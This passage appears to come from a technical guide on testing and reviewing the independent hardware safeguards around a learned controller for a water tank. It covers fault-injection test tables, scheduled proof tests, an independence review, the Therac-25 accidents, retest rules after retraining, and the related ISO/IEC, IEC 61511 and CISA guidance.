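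A simulation can include combinations of faults that would be too dangerous to try on the plant. For example, the real tank would overflow in about three minutes if the outlet were blocked and the switch broken. But physical tests can reveal effects that a simulation easily misses, such as hardware delays in a feedback loop, according to ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024).

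On the real tank, the technician works in this order:

1. Inject each form of artefact on one channel at a time.
2. Vary its size and duration, with values just below and just above each threshold.
3. Repeat it at intervals slightly shorter and slightly longer than each timer in the system.
4. Corrupt two channels together, first in the same direction and then in opposite directions.
5. Corrupt all three.
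6. Replace the controller with a signal source that holds the valve fully open, and test the switch and the flow cap.

The injected signal should enter ahead of the analogue filter. This still leaves the sensing line untested, so the technician also closes each line's isolating valve to produce a real frozen reading. A ruler on the tank wall shows the true level while the channels give false readings.

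New sensors usually agree too closely to show the worst case, so for the single-channel tests the technician makes the other two channels misread, one by 2 cm too high and one by 2 cm too low.

| Channels | Injected signal | Pass if |
|---|---|---|
| Each in turn | Zero, then the top of the range | Water stays at or below 1.04 m; disagreement alarm sounds |
| Each in turn | Drift of 1 cm a minute, up and then down | Water stays at or below 1.04 m; alarm sounds once the reading is more than 4 cm from another |
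| Each in turn | Full-range noise, then full-range swings with periods of one, two and four minutes | Water stays at or below 1.04 m |
| All | Zero for 1.9 s, once and then every 4 s | Water stays within 1 cm of 1.0 m |
| All | Zero for 1.9 s every 3 s, until the high-level switch trips | Water peaks at or below 1.44 m |
| All | Zero for 60 s, then true for 60 s, eight times | First peak at or below 1.13 m, later ones at or below 1.19 m |
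| All | 0.3 m too low for 30 minutes | Water settles at or below 1.30 m |
| Each pair | Zero on one, top of the range on the other | Water stays at or below 1.04 m |
| Each pair | Zero on both, until the high-level switch trips | Water peaks at or below 1.44 m |
| All | Top of the range, until the low-level switch trips | Heater's relay opens before the water falls to 0.2 m |
| High-level switch | High signal for 9 s, then for 11 s | Inlet stays open the first time and starts to close the second time |
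| High-level switch | High signal, broken for 1 s after every 8 s | Inlet starts to close within 15 s |
| None | Valve held fully open, switch bypassed, technician at a hand valve | Water settles at or below 1.70 m |

The heater should be disconnected during the test so that a failed switch does no damage. A repeatedly interrupted high signal imitates a loose contact, and a timer that resets at each interruption fails this test.

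Qantas flight 72 is the reason to test with repeated bursts as well as single ones. On the tank, the median completely removes a single 1.9 s burst, and it also removes bursts that come every 4 s. If they come every 3 s, more than half of the readings in the 4 s window are usually false, and the median's output is wrong about 90% of the time. A test with only single bursts would miss this failure.

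Stopping a test early can be just as misleading. With the valve held open, the water takes nearly half an hour to come within 1 cm of its resting level. After ten minutes it has reached only 1.54 m, which would look like a clear pass even if the valve let through more than 8.5 L/s.

### Compare the result with the bound

A peak above the bound means an assumption is wrong or the installation differs from the design. The designer has to find out which, because raising the pass limit would only hide the problem.

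A peak below the bound can also reveal a fault. The 1.44 m bound allows for ten years of ageing and a switch mounted 2 cm too high. With new equipment and the switch at 1.40 m, the water should peak at about 1.41 m. If it peaks at 1.43 m, either the switch is too high or the protection is already more than 20 s slower than it should be. If the water level doesn't change in a test that should change it, the technician should check that the false signal reached the controller.

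ISO/IEC gives the example of repeating the final on-site test of a safety stop to show statistically that its measurements stay within a set limit. Repeating the test works well for checking how long a valve takes to close. It is much less useful for estimating how often the valve will fail, because ten successful closings are still compatible with a 26% chance of failure each time.

### Failures that stay hidden

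Operators soon notice a jammed inlet valve because the water level changes. A failed high-level switch has no visible effect until the water reaches it. A missing flow limit also has no visible effect in normal operation, because the controller normally commands only 5 L/s. A level channel that freezes at 1.0 m while the controller holds the water there can go unnoticed for months, because its reading matches the other two.

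Each of these failures needs a scheduled test that makes the part do its job:

- **Frozen channel.** Every week, raise the set point by 10 cm. A frozen channel stays behind, and the disagreement alarm sounds.
- **Missing flow limit.** Every month, command 12 L/s for 30 s and watch the flow meter. The flow should stop at 8.5 L/s. If the limit is missing, the water rises by only about 10 cm during the test.
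- **Failed high-level switch.** Every year, raise the set point to 1.45 m. The water should trip the switch and the inlet should close.

The yearly test checks everything from the float to the valve while the protection stays in service. If the switch has failed, the controller stops the water at 1.45 m, which is 35 cm below the rim.

Lifting the float by hand is quicker, but it misses faults such as scale that keeps water away from the float. Suppose this shortcut finds 80% of failures and the technician does it every year, with a full test only every five years. Using the earlier failure rate of one per million hours, the chance that the switch is out of action when the water rises is

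0.8 × 0.0044 + 0.2 × 0.0219 = 0.0079

or about one in 130, compared with one in 230 for a full test every year.

When a test requires a bypass, the technician should bypass one channel at a time and keep the others in service, or have someone stand at a hand valve and watch the level. The bypass should end automatically after a set time. The switch at Buncefield was inoperable because its test lever lacked a padlock, so a second person should finish the test by triggering the switch once more and confirming that its signal arrives.

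The technician should also time the valve's first movement, before cleaning or greasing it. A valve that took 35 s to close when new should take about 37.5 s after a year of expected ageing. If it takes 45 s, its closing time has grown by about 29% in a year, and at that rate the protection would exceed the specified 134 s in less than five years.

### Ask what could change or disable the limit

A safeguard can pass every test and still depend on something that the controller can change. An independence review looks for these connections. Drawings may be out of date, so the reviewer should follow the cables and try each failure:

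| Question | Check on the tank |
|---|---|
| Can the controller change the limit? | Send the limiter a new value from the controller; the limiter must refuse it |
| Can the controller's network or a remote update change it? | Try from the network with an engineer's account; a change should require a key at the device |
| Do they share a sensor? | Disconnect all three level channels; the high-level switch must still shut the inlet |
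| Do they share a power supply? | Turn off the controller's supply; the switch must still shut the inlet |
| Do they share a clock? | Slow the controller's clock; the 10 s delay must still take 10 s |
| Who may bypass the safeguard? | Try with an ordinary operator's access; only named people should succeed |
| Does the system record a bypass? | Bypass the switch for a minute; the time and the person's name must appear in a log that the controller can't edit |

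Remote access needs particular attention with a learned controller, because its developers want data for retraining and a way to install new versions. CISA prefers designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. For the tank, the readings could leave through a one-way link, and a technician could install each new version on site. CISA also advises buyers to ask whether a product works without a constant internet connection and whether the operator can switch off its AI features.

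### The Therac-25

The designers of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, relied on software for safety. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) lists six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

The earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 used software to make manual operation more convenient. Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains that software completely controlled the Therac-25. The software also took over the safety checks, and the designers removed many of the hardware interlocks.

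A good safety record on the earlier machines could not have justified that change. An interlock can stop a dangerous command before it harms anyone, so years without an accident show only that the software and the interlocks are safe together. To find out whether the software is safe on its own, somebody has to record how often the interlocks act and why.

The corrective measures after the accidents included a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe radiation level and stops the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. It limits the harm without identifying the error, as the tank's flow cap does.

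Coding errors contributed to these accidents, but Leveson and Turner consider that unusual. Most computer-related accidents involve faulty requirements, such as ones that omit a condition nobody thought of. An acceptance test based only on the specification would miss the same condition, which is a good reason to test the switch and the cap with the worst possible command as well as the listed artefacts.

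Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation of the Therac-25 accidents, so only partial information exists on how the manufacturer developed and checked the software. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the remaining hardware backups. A reviewer who finds "hardware interlock" on a drawing should therefore check whether software controls it.

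### What to repeat after a change

The bounds of 1.44 and 1.70 m hold for any controller, so the technician doesn't need to repeat the switch and cap tests after the controller is retrained. The technician should still confirm that the limiter's firmware and settings match the last record, and has to repeat the tests for single channels, short bursts, 60 s bursts and offsets.

ISO/IEC recommends planning for such changes during development, with a protocol that sets out what to do when the model changes. For the tank, it could look like this:

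| Change | Repeat | No need to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | All tests whose bound depends on the controller; review of how often the switch trips | Switch and cap tests, if firmware and settings are unchanged |
| New level sensor | That channel's tests, including its damping setting; the network's response to the new sensor | Switch and cap tests |
| New limiter firmware | Cap and timer tests; independence review | Sensing-line tests |
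| New inlet valve or supply pressure | Flow and closing-time measurements; all bounds | Selector tests |
| New outlet pipe | Drain-time measurement; all bounds | Selector tests |

Changes to the plant are easy to overlook because they don't alter the controller or the safeguards. The flow through an open valve grows roughly with the square root of the pressure, so if the water company raises the supply pressure by 20%, a valve that passed 8.5 L/s will pass 9.3 L/s. If the switch failed, the water would then rise towards 1.86 m and overflow.

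Retraining can also increase the risk without changing a bound. Suppose the old controller let the water reach the switch once every 20 years and the new one lets it once every two. The switch is as reliable as before, but it has to work about ten times as often, so the expected number of times it fails when needed rises almost tenfold. The operator should count the trips after every retraining.

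ISO/IEC covers this case in an example classification of AI uses. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the safety function has to act. At level D, separation and control of the AI's behaviour prevent any effect on the safety function. The tank's learned controller fits level C. The scheme allows learning during operation only at level D, so the tank's network would have to stay fixed between tested versions. ISO/IEC's reason is that a model that keeps changing gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

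### What standards and official guidance ask for

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, requires regular tests that follow a written procedure and cover the whole chain from sensor to valve. It also requires plants to analyze the effects of any change to the safety system before making it, and to use other protective measures while part of the system is bypassed.

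TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. It covers non-AI safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, as well as AI used inside safety functions. ISO/IEC notes that established safety standards don't deal with AI in safety functions, and that some forbid it. TR 5469 also warns that simple output limits can restrict a learned component so much that it just mimics the limiter, which removes the benefit of using a learned component.

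ISO/IEC is preparing a successor with the same title, the technical specification TS 22440. The planned first part, which the German standards body DIN lists among its projects as *Artificial intelligence*, will set requirements and again include non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI. Part 3, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

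In their voluntary joint principles, CISA and its government partners ask owners to set safe operating limits, log the AI system's inputs and outputs, and include its failures in their safety procedures. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial plants.

They also ask for a way to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI system performs badly. That helps when the controller is at fault, but it doesn't fix faulty readings. If all the tank's channels read zero, a conventional controller opens the valve just as a learned one might. The changeover can also fail unnoticed, so it needs its own scheduled test.

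In the principles, CISA expects that software safety thresholds can shift from set values to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. This could weaken a fixed safeguard. An anomaly detector may catch subtler faults, but it has the same weakness as alarm-based bounds. On the tank, a detector could give operators an earlier warning while the high-level switch stays at 1.4 m.
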